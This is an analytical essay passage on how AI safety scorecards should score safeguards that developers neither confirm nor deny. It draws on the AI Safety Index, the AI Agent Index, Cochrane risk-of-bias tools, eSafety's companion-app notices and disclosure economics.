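
For some safeguards, an evaluator has no reasonable starting rate. For example, nobody outside the AI developers has a sample for estimating how many of them could keep a determined foreign intelligence service away from their models. An evaluator who published 0.4 for such a safeguard would be claiming more knowledge than anyone outside the developer has. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford University, recommends numerical estimates for AI risks that can be modelled, but warns that for others the error bars are unacceptably large. In those cases, it suggests working through scenarios and sources of harm, and conveying the level of risk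 clearly.

### A scorecard that leaves it to the reviewers

The Future of Life Institute has no fixed rule for unconfirmed safeguards. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, grouping the indicators into six domains such as risk assessment and governance. The evidence came from public sources and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew about.

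The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided what mattered most. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth zero.

| Company | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
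| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

(The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table of grades and a C+ in its text.)

The institute cannot check companies' claims independently and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. In effect, it gives every claim in those reports a probability of 1. An evaluator making a real estimate would give some of those claims a lower probability, especially if the company had broken earlier promises. The reviewers did something like this for whistleblowing. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but they lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising it.

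The reviewers have a harder time when a company says nothing about a safeguard. The institute concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It therefore chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies, and left out the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough about it. This avoids a blind guess, but it means the final grade doesn't reflect a very important safeguard.

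The reviewers disagreed where evidence was missing. On governance and accountability, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. All three still got an F in that domain, as they probably would have if the institute had told its reviewers to count unconfirmed safeguards as absent. Leaving the matter to judgement therefore did not make the grades noticeably milder, but it did make them harder to interpret, because a reader cannot tell which reviewers were estimating and which were penalising missing evidence.

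### Disagreement and familiarity

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain score of 2.0 could therefore come from a panel whose members all gave a C, or from one split evenly between A and F. A reader would want to know which, since an even split between A and F means the experts do not know. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the range of grades without names.

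Other methods try to reduce the disagreement itself. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades. This would have suited the governance question, because the reviewers drew different conclusions from the same lack of evidence. But discussion can also lead a panel to agree on a mistake, so an evaluator should keep both rounds of grades.

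Familiar companies are likely to do better under the best-estimate rule. Google can get credit for its long experience of protecting data, while a start-up with equally good security gets the average score for start-ups. The start-up can respond by producing evidence, but Google may never need to. Reviewers are also likely to know more people at some companies than at others. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

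The institute sensibly gave the panel a summary of the rules that apply to Chinese developers, since some reviewers might know little about Chinese law. China requires security assessments before some AI services launch, and it requires labels on AI-generated content. A Chinese company that publishes little may be doing both because it has to, and a reviewer used to American companies' voluntary pledges could easily miss that.

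Evaluators could fix the starting rate for each safeguard before they look at any company, and publish every adjustment they make afterwards. A start-up could then see, for example, that it lost 0.3 of a point for having no track record, and dispute the deduction.

Evaluators could also record their estimates and check them as facts emerge. If only half of the safeguards they had given a 0.8 probability of existing turned out to exist, they would know to be more sceptical. But the facts often emerge through lawsuits, leaks and security breaches, which are more likely when a safeguard is missing. Evaluators who lowered their estimates after every scandal, and never heard about the safeguards that worked, would end up too pessimistic.

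## The case for reporting unconfirmed safeguards separately

The count-as-absent and best-estimate rules both reduce an evaluator's findings to one number, and readers can't recover the findings from it. Under the count-as-absent rule, a product with five of its ten safeguards confirmed scores 50% whether the evaluator knows the other five are missing or knows nothing about them.

The separate-category rule distinguishes failing to find a safeguard from establishing that there is none. Readers can calculate either kind of score from A's separate counts, but they could not recover those counts from a published score of 50%.

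People also respond differently to an unconfirmed safeguard than to a missing one. A business that wants to buy an AI agent can ask the vendor about an unconfirmed sandbox and refuse to sign until it gets an answer. If the sandbox is definitely missing, the business has to build one or choose another agent. A regulator would ask for documents in the first case and might order a fix in the second. The developer may only need to write a page of documentation to confirm a safeguard, but may need months of engineering to add a missing one.

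### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index applies this rule throughout. *Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in all, ranging from price and legal owner to approval requirements and sandboxing. Seven experts each took particular fields rather than particular agents, so the same person judged a given feature for every agent. They relied on public information and opened accounts or demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved.

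They wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent, and "Not applicable" when a field was irrelevant to the agent. They kept the first two labels separate partly because they worried that people would quote the gaps selectively to misrepresent an agent.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, so there are 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with about 8% of the other 1,110 fields. Developers disclosed much more about what their agents do than about how they keep them safe.

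Those 135 blanks are not necessarily failings. One of the eight fields records known security incidents, and a blank there, if it means anything, is a good sign. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a documented safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues point out that the others may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

The published totals differ because the researchers revised the paper. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, dated 20 February 2026, gives 198 blank fields out of 1,350, as did the first version of the paper. The revised paper and the AI Agent Index website give 227. The number of blank safety fields rose only from 133 to 135, so nearly all of the increase came from other fields.

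The first version also seems to have swapped two labels. It listed 67 of 104 safety fields as blank for browser agents and 25 of 40 for enterprise agents. But there are five browser agents and 13 enterprise agents, with eight safety fields each, so the 104 fields must belong to the enterprise agents. The University of Cambridge page repeats the mistake, listing browser agents as the worst for missing safety information, at 64%. With the labels corrected, enterprise agents are at 64% and browser agents at 63%, practically a tie. Readers can catch this kind of error only when evaluators publish their counts.

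The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% replied in some form, and only four out of 30 sent substantive comments. An evaluator who adopts separate labels should therefore expect many items to stay unconfirmed even after asking the companies.

The labels seem workable. A second expert reviewed every entry, and the reviewers resolved discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields. That is far less disagreement than in the White House commitments study, where two scorers initially differed on about a quarter of the items. However, the comparison makes the index look more reliable than it should, because checking someone else's entry tends to produce less disagreement than scoring from scratch.

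### Ranges, coverage and withheld grades

The index has no overall score, but a scorecard that includes one can still show what is unconfirmed. The simplest way is to report the score as a range. The low end is the share of safeguards confirmed present, and the high end also counts the unconfirmed ones. The table adds a third product, C, to the earlier two.

| Product | Present | Absent | Unconfirmed | Range | Share of items settled |
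|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50–90% | 60% |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30–50% | 80% |

B scores 60% and C can score at most 50%, so B ranks above C whether or not C's two unconfirmed safeguards exist. A can at worst tie with C. The evidence doesn't settle whether A or B is ahead, because B's score falls within A's possible range. Confirming any two of A's unconfirmed safeguards would put A ahead of B.

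Two agents can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Suppose both run on the same underlying model, and the only unconfirmed safeguards for either are two filters that the model's developer may have built in. The first agent has six other safeguards and the second has five, which gives ranges of 60–80% and 50–70%. Each filter exists in both agents or in neither, so the first agent leads by ten points in every case. This may come up often, since almost all the agents in the index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

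A range can also make the evidence look vaguer than it is. If A's four open safeguards are independent and have the invented probabilities used earlier, the true score has only about a 3% chance of being 50% and the same chance of being 90%. An evaluator with decent estimates of those probabilities could publish "probably about 70%, and between 50% and 90%".

Another option is to print the score beside the share of items that the evaluator settled either way. A would get "50% confirmed, 60% of items settled". An evaluator who left the open items out of the score could instead print "83%, based on 60% of items". That is accurate, but many readers would remember only the 83%.

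The evaluator can also withhold a grade when too few items are settled. With a minimum of 70%, B and C would get grades and A would not. This avoids grading a product on little evidence, but it can leave out the products people most need to know about. In the first version of the index, with the swapped labels corrected, the researchers found information for 57% of the safety fields for chat agents, 38% for browser agents and 36% for enterprise agents. A scorecard that required half of the items to be settled would grade a typical chat agent but not a typical browser agent, even though browser agents give users few chances to step in once a task has started.

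A minimum also lets developers avoid a bad grade by withholding information. If B's developer hadn't disclosed that four safeguards were missing, only 60% of B's items would be settled, and B would have no grade instead of a mediocre one. Evaluators can make this less attractive by keeping ungraded products in the main list, with the reason beside each name. They should also withhold a grade when a critical item is unsettled, however many others are settled. For example, a companion chatbot shouldn't get a grade while its crisis detection is unconfirmed, even if nine other safeguards are settled.

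### The "unclear" rating in medical reviews

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, has long experience with a label like "unconfirmed". In 2008 it introduced a tool for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased the result. Reviewers rated the risk of bias as "low", "high" or "unclear" on each of several points, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and whether it reported outcomes selectively.

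Cochrane reviewers often chose "unclear". *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* (Jørgensen, Paludan-Müller and colleagues, 2016) examined 100 Cochrane reviews covering 1,242 trials. Reviewers had rated 89% of the trials "unclear" on at least one standard point, and only 6% "low" risk on all of them. Many of the gaps in reporting were real. In *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews*, 5,706 of 10,103 trials had no description of how the researchers randomised patients.

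The ratings were hard to use because so few trials were rated "low" throughout. Seventy of the 100 reviews had planned to test whether their conclusions depended on the weaker trials, but only 19 reported doing so. Most of the others said they had too few trials overall or too few with a low risk of bias. Jørgensen and colleagues thought that reviewers could often have resolved an "unclear" by writing to the trial's authors or searching public registers, and that some may have settled for it after reading only the published report. The label could also hide bad practice. *Quality of randomized controlled trials of new generation antidepressants and antipsychotics* reports that, after interviews with trial authors, 20 of 32 trials rated "unclear" on randomisation turned out to be high-risk.

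Cochrane's 2019 revision of its risk-of-bias tool limited when reviewers can give a neutral answer. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) describes the new tool, in which reviewers answer factual questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A "probably yes" counts the same as a "yes". Reviewers may choose "no information" only when the details are missing and a guess either way would be unreasonable. For example, if an experienced trials unit runs a large trial and its short journal article doesn't explain the randomisation, reviewers would normally answer "probably yes" and write down why. The answers lead to a judgement of "low risk of bias", "some concerns" or "high risk of bias".

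Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, argue that answering "unclear" passes up reasonable inferences. For most items, their newer instrument offers only "definitely yes", "probably yes", "probably no" and "definitely no". They also separate what happened in the trial from how much bias it caused. But they report that reviewers using the 2019 tool often disagreed, partly because it is so complicated. Replacing a neutral label with inference therefore didn't make that tool's ratings reliable.

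AI evaluators can borrow the requirement to look harder before marking an item "unconfirmed". They could send the developer a specific question, search for outside research and record both steps. They should be more careful about borrowing the answer "probably yes". A reviewer can infer a good deal from a trials unit's experience because such units routinely randomise properly. Few AI safeguards are that routine, and a developer's reputation is a poor substitute. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* recommends that review teams document when they consider it reasonable to assume something about unreported information, and scorecards could publish a similar list.

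### Mistral and safeguards left to the customer

Mistral, which came last in the 2026 *AI Safety Index*, objected that some of the missing safeguards were not its job. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers. In a statement reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that businesses decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. It argued that the index's approach penalises open-source work.

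In scorecard terms, Mistral wants "not applicable" where an evaluator might write "absent" or "unconfirmed". If A's developer persuaded the evaluator that none of A's four open safeguards applied, A's score would rise from 50% to 83%.

The objection is right about some safeguards. Mistral can't check the ages of people using a chatbot that another company built on a downloaded Mistral model, or stop that chatbot partway through a task. An evaluator should score those items for the company that runs the chatbot. If a model developer runs its own chatbot, the items apply to that product.

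But a company can test a model before releasing it, publish the results and protect whistleblowers whether or not customers can download the weights. The Future of Life Institute graded Mistral partly on such measures, and according to Axios, Mistral did not answer its survey. Open release doesn't explain a lack of documentation either. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford CRFM, found in 2025 that five open-weight developers outscored eight closed ones in every area of transparency, yet Mistral scored zero on basic information about its models. The index measures disclosure, not whether Mistral's models are safe, but it weakens the claim that openness accounts for the gaps.

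"Not applicable" would also mislead the customer who has to supply the safeguard. The same problem arises with platforms for building agents. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of 13 enterprise agents had options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandboxing or other containment. With a label such as "left to the customer", a business would know that the safeguard matters and that the business has to provide it. The evaluator could then score the developer on whether it supplies the tools and instructions to do so.

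### Whether readers will accept anything but a grade

A single grade can hide missing answers, though critics of separate reporting can fairly say that readers and journalists want one number. Axios's story on the *AI Safety Index* listed the failing grades several paragraphs before it mentioned that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral hadn't answered the survey. Those four included all three companies with an F, so a reader who stopped at the grades would not know that missing answers might have contributed to them.

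American hospital ratings show what can happen when a rater counts missing data toward a grade. Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that grades hospitals on safety, automatically gave its lowest scores on some measures to hospitals that declined its voluntary survey (Mayer, 2026, *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*). According to Healthcare Dive, five Florida hospitals scored 370 out of 400 on four measures in 2021, when they took part, but 60 under the later method. Four of them received an F at some point. Administrators testified that one patient at first refused surgery for fear of dying at the hospital, and that another left against medical advice after learning of the grade.

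This evidence is limited because the administrators were suing Leapfrog and only two patients were involved, but the testimony suggests that people can take a grade built on missing answers as a warning about danger. Publishing the method may not prevent this, since Leapfrog Group already makes its full methodology public and lets anyone look up a hospital's result on each measure. *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in March 2026 that the method "misrepresents hospital safety" and broke Florida's consumer protection law. If a grade merges the two findings, readers who look only at the grade cannot tell them apart.

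The hospital case doesn't show how patients would have read "not enough information", and a neutral label could give too favorable an impression. In laboratory experiments, people are often too trusting when a seller withholds information. If scorecard readers react the same way, a developer with a missing safeguard would prefer "unconfirmed" to "absent". If B's developer hid its four missing safeguards, B's result would change from 60% to a range of 60–100%, which looks better than its true score.

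The label "not demonstrated" can counter some of this, because it is as accurate as "unconfirmed" and less comfortable for the developer. The headline on the University of Cambridge page about bots that "lack basic safety disclosures" shows that a short phrase can keep the distinction and still sound critical. The accusation in the article that developers are "withholding evidence" is less careful, because it assumes that they have some.

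A website that ranks products from best to worst must still choose a scoring rule to place A, even if it labels A neutrally. Sorting by the midpoint of each range treats every unconfirmed safeguard as having an even chance of existing, and sorting by the high end rewards developers for withholding information. If the site sorts by the low end, B's developer can't move up the list by withholding information. The site can then show A as "at least 50%" with its full range beside it, though A ranks where it would under the count-as-absent rule.

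## Does a developer's silence mean the safeguard is missing?

Whether product A should rank below product B depends on how often a safeguard exists when its developer has said nothing about it. That frequency varies a good deal between safeguards, and a short calculation shows why.

### Calculating the probability

Let π be the share of comparable products that have the safeguard. Let *a* be the chance that a developer with the safeguard shows it, and *b* the chance that a developer without it says so. Some silent developers have the safeguard but don't show it, and they account for π(1 − *a*) of all products. The rest lack it and don't say so, and they account for (1 − π)(1 − *b*). The probability that a silent developer has the safeguard is therefore:

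π(1 − *a*) / [π(1 − *a*) + (1 − π)(1 − *b*)]

Suppose that 60 of every 100 products have the safeguard and that no developer admits to lacking it, so π is 0.6 and *b* is 0. If the safeguard is worth advertising, as parental controls are, perhaps 70% of the developers that have it will show it. That leaves 18 silent developers with the safeguard and 40 without it, so the probability that a silent developer has it is 18/58, or about 0.31.

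Developers are less likely to publicise a security measure, such as a programme to detect insider threats. If only 20% of the 60 developers that have one disclose it, the other 48 stay silent, along with the 40 that lack one. The probability that a silent developer has the measure is then 48/88, or about 0.55, barely below the evaluator's initial 0.6.

A overtakes B once the average probability that A has each of its four unconfirmed safeguards passes 0.25. If A's developer has said nothing about any of them, A still leads, scoring 62% if all four are features worth advertising and 72% if all four are security measures usually kept quiet. The lead is fragile in the first case. It would disappear if developers who had such a feature showed it more than 78% of the time, or if fewer than 53% of products had it.

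Both probabilities are well below the 0.9 threshold from the earlier 9-to-1 example, so a cautious evaluator could still give both safeguards a zero.

Other values give very different results.

| Safeguard | π | *a* | *b* | Probability that it exists, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature worth advertising | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Security measure usually kept quiet | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 |
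| Measure that works only if people know about it | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Quiet measure that few products have | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Quiet measure that half of those without it admit to lacking | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, belong in the third row. They only work if outsiders know about them, so a developer that offers one has a strong reason to publicise it. In the White House commitments study, Wang and colleagues gave companies an average of 34% for bounties, and eight of the 16 scored zero. Those zeros are better evidence of a missing safeguard than the zeros behind the 17% average for protecting model weights. Even so, Salesforce had a bounty programme but didn't receive the point for including AI systems because it hadn't specified that the programme covered them.

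In the last row, silence raises the probability that the safeguard exists, because developers without it are more likely to speak up than developers with it. This is probably rare when disclosure is voluntary.

Whether a developer appears silent also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches. Wang and colleagues complain that companies bury important documents several layers deep on their websites. If 70% of developers with a feature publish something about it but the evaluator finds only half of those statements, *a* is 0.35, and the probability that an apparently silent developer has the feature is 0.49 instead of 0.31.

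An evaluator can multiply the starting odds by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), which is 0.3 for the advertised feature and 0.8 for the quiet one. The earlier estimate for A's age-estimation safeguard used a multiplier of 1, which is correct only if developers with and without the safeguard are equally likely to disclose whether they have it. With a multiplier of 0.3, the estimated probability would fall from 0.20 to 0.07.

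### What medical papers leave out

Clinical trials can help test this reasoning, because researchers can sometimes compare what a trial did with what its authors published. *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) compared 58 papers from the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded cancer research network in the United States and Canada, with the protocols for the 56 trials behind them. The group's statistical office verified the data.

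All the trials had concealed allocation, so the staff enrolling a patient could not know which treatment came next. Yet 34 of the 58 papers didn't report it. The table also covers calculating in advance how many patients the trial needed, analysing patients in the group they were assigned to ("intention to treat"), and accounting for those who dropped out. Its last column assumes that every paper reporting a step was correct.

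| Step | Done | Reported | Done, among papers that didn't report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 58 | 24 | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Sample size calculation | 44 | 9 | 35 of 49 (71%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 48 | 40 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Account of drop-outs | 53 | 53 | 0 of 5 (0%) |

In the same set of papers, a reader who assumed that unreported steps were not taken would have been wrong every time about concealment but right every time about drop-outs.

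Soares and colleagues caution that their sample may not represent trials in general. The National Cancer Institute funded the group and had to approve its protocols, so π was unusually high for some of these steps. Handoll (2004) replied in *Quality of trial methods is not good in all disciplines* that such an established and motivated group was likely to design its trials well. An older study of 63 breast cancer trials, which Soares and colleagues cite, concluded instead that faulty reporting reflected faulty methods.

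Asking authors directly produced a similar spread. *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment* covers 98 trials whose authors answered questions about their methods. Where the paper hadn't mentioned concealment, 96% of authors said they had used it. Where it hadn't mentioned whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, only 20% said they had kept patients unaware. Papers omitted concealment in 55% of cases and patients' knowledge in only 26%, so the less common omission was the stronger sign that a safeguard was missing.

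However, authors have a reason to describe their own trials favourably, and trial protocols showed adequate concealment much less often. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols and the published reports* (2005) examined 102 trials approved by ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. In 96 of them, the published report left it unclear whether the researchers had concealed allocation. The protocols showed adequate concealment in 15 of these 96 trials (16%) and inadequate concealment in one, but were also unclear for the other 80. Under looser criteria, 83 trials had unclear reports, and the protocols showed adequate concealment in 33 of them (40%).

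The 96% depends on trusting authors, while the 16% counts only what a protocol spelled out, so the two figures contradict each other less than they seem to. An AI evaluator could face the same gap even after obtaining a developer's internal documents, because engineers may not have written down a safeguard they built.

Silence can mean opposite things even within one group of trials. *Shenfu Injection for Intradialytic Hypotension* reviewed eight trials of a treatment for low blood pressure during dialysis. All eight papers mentioned random allocation without describing the method, and none gave information about concealment. The reviewers reached five trials' authors by phone and learned that all five trials had been randomised properly, but the calls identified no trial with adequate concealment.

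Explicit claims can be more misleading than silence. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* found that only about 7% of trials described as randomised met the criteria for randomisation. False claims also make silence weaker evidence that a safeguard is missing, because they remove developers without the safeguard from the silent group. Suppose 30% of developers without the advertised feature claim to have it. The silent group then contains 18 developers with the feature and 28 without it, and the probability that a silent developer has the feature rises from 0.31 to 0.39.

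### When the company has something to sell

The cancer researchers gained little by not reporting good methods. An AI company has stronger reasons to be selective about what it publishes, so antidepressant trials are a closer comparison. Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use for approval, so researchers can find the ones that were never published in a journal.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* follows 105 such trials. The FDA considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published all but one of the positive trials and 25 of the others, so 27 of the 28 unpublished trials were unfavourable. In the formula, π is 0.50, *a* is 0.98 and *b* is 0.48, which gives a probability of 0.04 that an unpublished trial was positive. Because almost all the positive trials were published,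 non-publication was nearly conclusive evidence of an unfavourable result, even though about half of the unfavourable trials were published too.

The drug vilazodone is the most extreme example of this pattern. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that journals published both of its positive trials and none of its five negative ones. The study also found that the share of negative trials that journals reported in line with the FDA's findings rose from 11% for older antidepressants to 47% for newer ones. Because disclosure habits can change in this way, an evaluator who estimates *a* and *b* from old cases may misread silence today.

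The comparison with drug trials works best for safeguards that help sell a product. A crisis detector might help sell a chatbot to schools, as a positive trial helps sell a drug, so a developer that had a detector would probably mention it. The comparison is weaker for security measures, which a company may keep quiet about even when they are good. Some companion apps may also have a commercial reason to play down a safeguard, since an app that attracts adults with uncensored romance has little to gain from advertising its filters.

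### What four companion apps disclosed when they had to

When an AI developer doesn't mention a safeguard, outsiders seldom learn whether it exists. They did learn that Google DeepMind had classifiers against biological misuse, which its own report didn't mention. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has since obtained a larger set of such answers, described in its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

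On 16 October 2025, the regulator sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, all among the most popular companion services with Australian children. The notices required the companies to answer detailed questions about July to September 2025, covering age checks, enforcement of terms of service, safety staff, training data, red-teaming and the handling of harmful prompts and outputs. Chub AI answered even though it had blocked Australian users from 1 October.

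| Safeguard | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Directs users to help when a prompt mentions self-harm | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Checks prompts for self-harm | All models | Some models | Half of models | No |
| Checks outputs for self-harm | All relevant models | All but one relevant model | Some models | No |
| Red-teaming | All models | All models | Some models | Some models |
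| Dedicated safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

eSafety expected truthful answers but ran no technical tests to verify them. The "no" entries are still fairly reliable, because a company gains nothing by telling a regulator that it lacks a safeguard it has. The "yes" entries are unverified claims.

The regulator recorded some gaps in the companies' terms of service, although it wasn't studying what silence means. Chub AI's terms didn't mention self-harm, and the company took no action on it. Nomi's terms didn't specifically prohibit using the service for instruction in self-harm or suicide, but the company checked prompts for self-harm on half of its models. An evaluator who read only the terms would have found the same gap in both and couldn't have known that only Nomi checked for self-harm.

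Chub AI's terms also did not mention pornography. The company told eSafety that it had blocked all adult-oriented companions for Australian users from July 2025, so a safeguard of sorts existed. But Australians who searched for some of these companions saw a message advising them to use a VPN, a tool that can disguise a user's location.

Three omissions at two companies are not enough to estimate *a*, and the companies may have described their safeguards elsewhere. The answers are more useful for estimating π. None of the four had robust age checks, for example, and age verification was also uncommon among the 25 chatbots that Brewster and colleagues examined. If only one companion app in ten has a robust age check, the probability that a silent developer has one is at most 0.1, provided that developers with the check are at least as likely to speak up as those without it. Counting the check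 as absent would then be nearly the same as using a best estimate.

Compulsory questions still left some safeguards unclear. eSafety lists Chai among the services that failed to direct users to help over self-harm, but it also reports Chai's statement that a substitute model took over such conversations and provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". The main text of the findings implies that 17% of Nomi's models had no check for self-harm in their outputs, while the chart description gives 83%.

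Sometimes the companies didn't have the answer. When eSafety asked how often their detection tools made mistakes, Chub AI said it had no error rates. Nomi said it had stopped recording them for some tools and didn't know them for others. A developer that doesn't answer an evaluator's question like this may never have measured what the evaluator is asking about.

The wording of a question can also make a safeguard look missing. All four companies said they did not use sentiment analysis, which assesses whether a message is positive or negative, to spot users in distress. But Character.AI, Chai and Nomi reported other ways of detecting when a conversation was going wrong. Chai called sentiment analysis unsuitable for fiction and said it instead classified what the user was trying to do. Scorers would record four absences if the checklist item were "sentiment analysis", but three unverified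 claims if it were "a way to detect distress".

### Corrections before publication

Companies sometimes supply missing information when an evaluator is about to publish. When eSafety consulted Character.AI and Chai again before releasing its findings, Character.AI reported that it had introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026, and Chai reported that, as of 8 March 2026, it no longer offered free access in Australia.

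These replies described changes made after the period eSafety had asked about, so they didn't disprove its findings that safeguards were missing. The regulator kept the original findings and printed the updates beside them. Scorecards should do the same, because a late reply can mean that the developer had the safeguard all along or that it has just built one. Only the first kind of reply helps an evaluator work out what silence usually means.

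Corrections are also one-sided, because a developer has every reason to report a safeguard that the evaluator missed and no reason to report credit it didn't deserve. The developers rated by the Foundation Model Transparency Index have likewise disclosed new information during the rating process, but a collection of such cases would overstate how often a developer that says nothing about a safeguard has it in place.

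If a developer sees a draft that marks a safeguard "not demonstrated" and doesn't reply, this second silence is further evidence that the safeguard is missing. How strong the evidence is depends on how often developers reply. After the first silence, the probability that the quiet security measure exists is 0.55. If 80% of the developers that had it but kept quiet would confirm it when asked, a second silence lowers the probability to 0.19, and A falls behind B if all four of its open safeguards are like this. If only about 23% would reply, as in the AI Agent Index, the probability falls only to 0.48.

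## Does a penalty for silence make developers disclose more?

The formula for interpreting silence treats developers' disclosure habits as fixed, but developers can read a scorecard's rules before deciding what to publish. If scoring silence as zero leads more of them to disclose their safeguards, silence becomes stronger evidence that a safeguard is missing. For the security measure that 60% of products have, a rise from 20% to 95% in the share of owners who disclose it would cut the probability that a silent developer has it from 0.55 to 0.07, so a zero that was badly wrong at first would become nearly right.

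Shlegeris's dilemma assumes that punishing silence makes developers disclose more but makes ratings somewhat less believable. Economists have studied the first effect since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers that sellers may reveal everything even if nobody sets out to punish silence.

### Why silence should disappear

Suppose 100 firms sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its product's quality, can prove it at no cost, and wants readers to think as highly of the product as possible. A firm can stay silent but cannot lie.

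If every firm stayed silent, readers would put each of them at 50, the average. Any firm above 50 would then gain by disclosing. A firm at 80, for example, would gain 30 points. Once those firms have disclosed, readers know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 50 and average 25. Firms above 25 then have a reason to disclose, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5. After seven rounds, only firms with a quality below 1 are still silent, so readers can infer that a silent firm is among the worst.

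The argument doesn't depend on firms' quality being evenly spread. Suppose readers give silent firms some score *s* above the minimum. Every firm better than *s* will disclose, so the silent firms are all at *s* or below, and their average is below *s*. Readers have therefore scored them too high, and only the minimum score avoids this error.

For a yes-or-no safeguard, the process takes a single step. Developers with a crisis detector prove that they have it, so only those without one stay silent. An evaluator's best estimate for a silent developer would then be zero, the same as under the count-as-absent rule. The choice between the two rules matters only because, in practice, many developers don't disclose safeguards they have.

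### When disclosure costs something

Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure has a cost. A manager has information about an asset's true value and considers how releasing it would affect the market price. The manager discloses only news that is good enough, and the cost creates that cut-off. The equivalent for an AI developer might be staff time, a hint to attackers or competitors, or a document that could turn up in a lawsuit.

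Suppose disclosing lowers the payoff of each of the 100 firms by 10 points. A firm will disclose only if its quality minus 10 is more than the score it would get for silence. Let *t* be the cut-off quality. Silent firms have qualities between 0 and *t*, so readers who infer correctly score them at *t*/2. A firm at the cut-off does equally well either way, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2, and *t* is 20. The 20 firms below the cut-off stay silent and score 10, which is their true average.

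Now suppose a scorecard gives silent firms zero. A firm will disclose whenever its quality minus 10 is above zero, so the cut-off falls to 10. Only ten firms stay silent, but they score zero when their average quality is 5.

The penalty brings ten more disclosures, but it makes the scorecard underrate the firms that remain silent by an average of 5 points. The ten newly open firms are also worse off. A firm at 15 could previously stay silent and score 10. Now it gives up 10 to prove that it deserves 15, which leaves it with 5.

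Whether the penalty makes scores less accurate depends on how accuracy is measured. The score for a typical silent firm is off by 5 points under either rule. When readers infer correctly, some scores are too high and others too low, so the errors cancel out. Under the penalty, every error is an underestimate. But the penalty leaves fewer silent firms, so the average error across all 100 firms is smaller, at least while disclosure is a small burden.

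| Cost of disclosing | Treatment of silence | Silent firms | Their score | Their true average | Average error across all 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Correct inference | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Zero | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 80 | Correct inference | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 80 | Zero | 80 | 0 | 40 | 32 |

If disclosing harms a firm as much as losing 80 points would, and readers correctly infer what silence implies, no firm discloses and every firm scores 50. Scoring silence as zero gets the best 20 firms to disclose, but it underrates the other 80 firms by an average of 40 points and makes the scorecard less accurate overall. A penalty therefore works much better for parental controls, which a developer can describe in a sentence, than for security measures that a full description would weaken.

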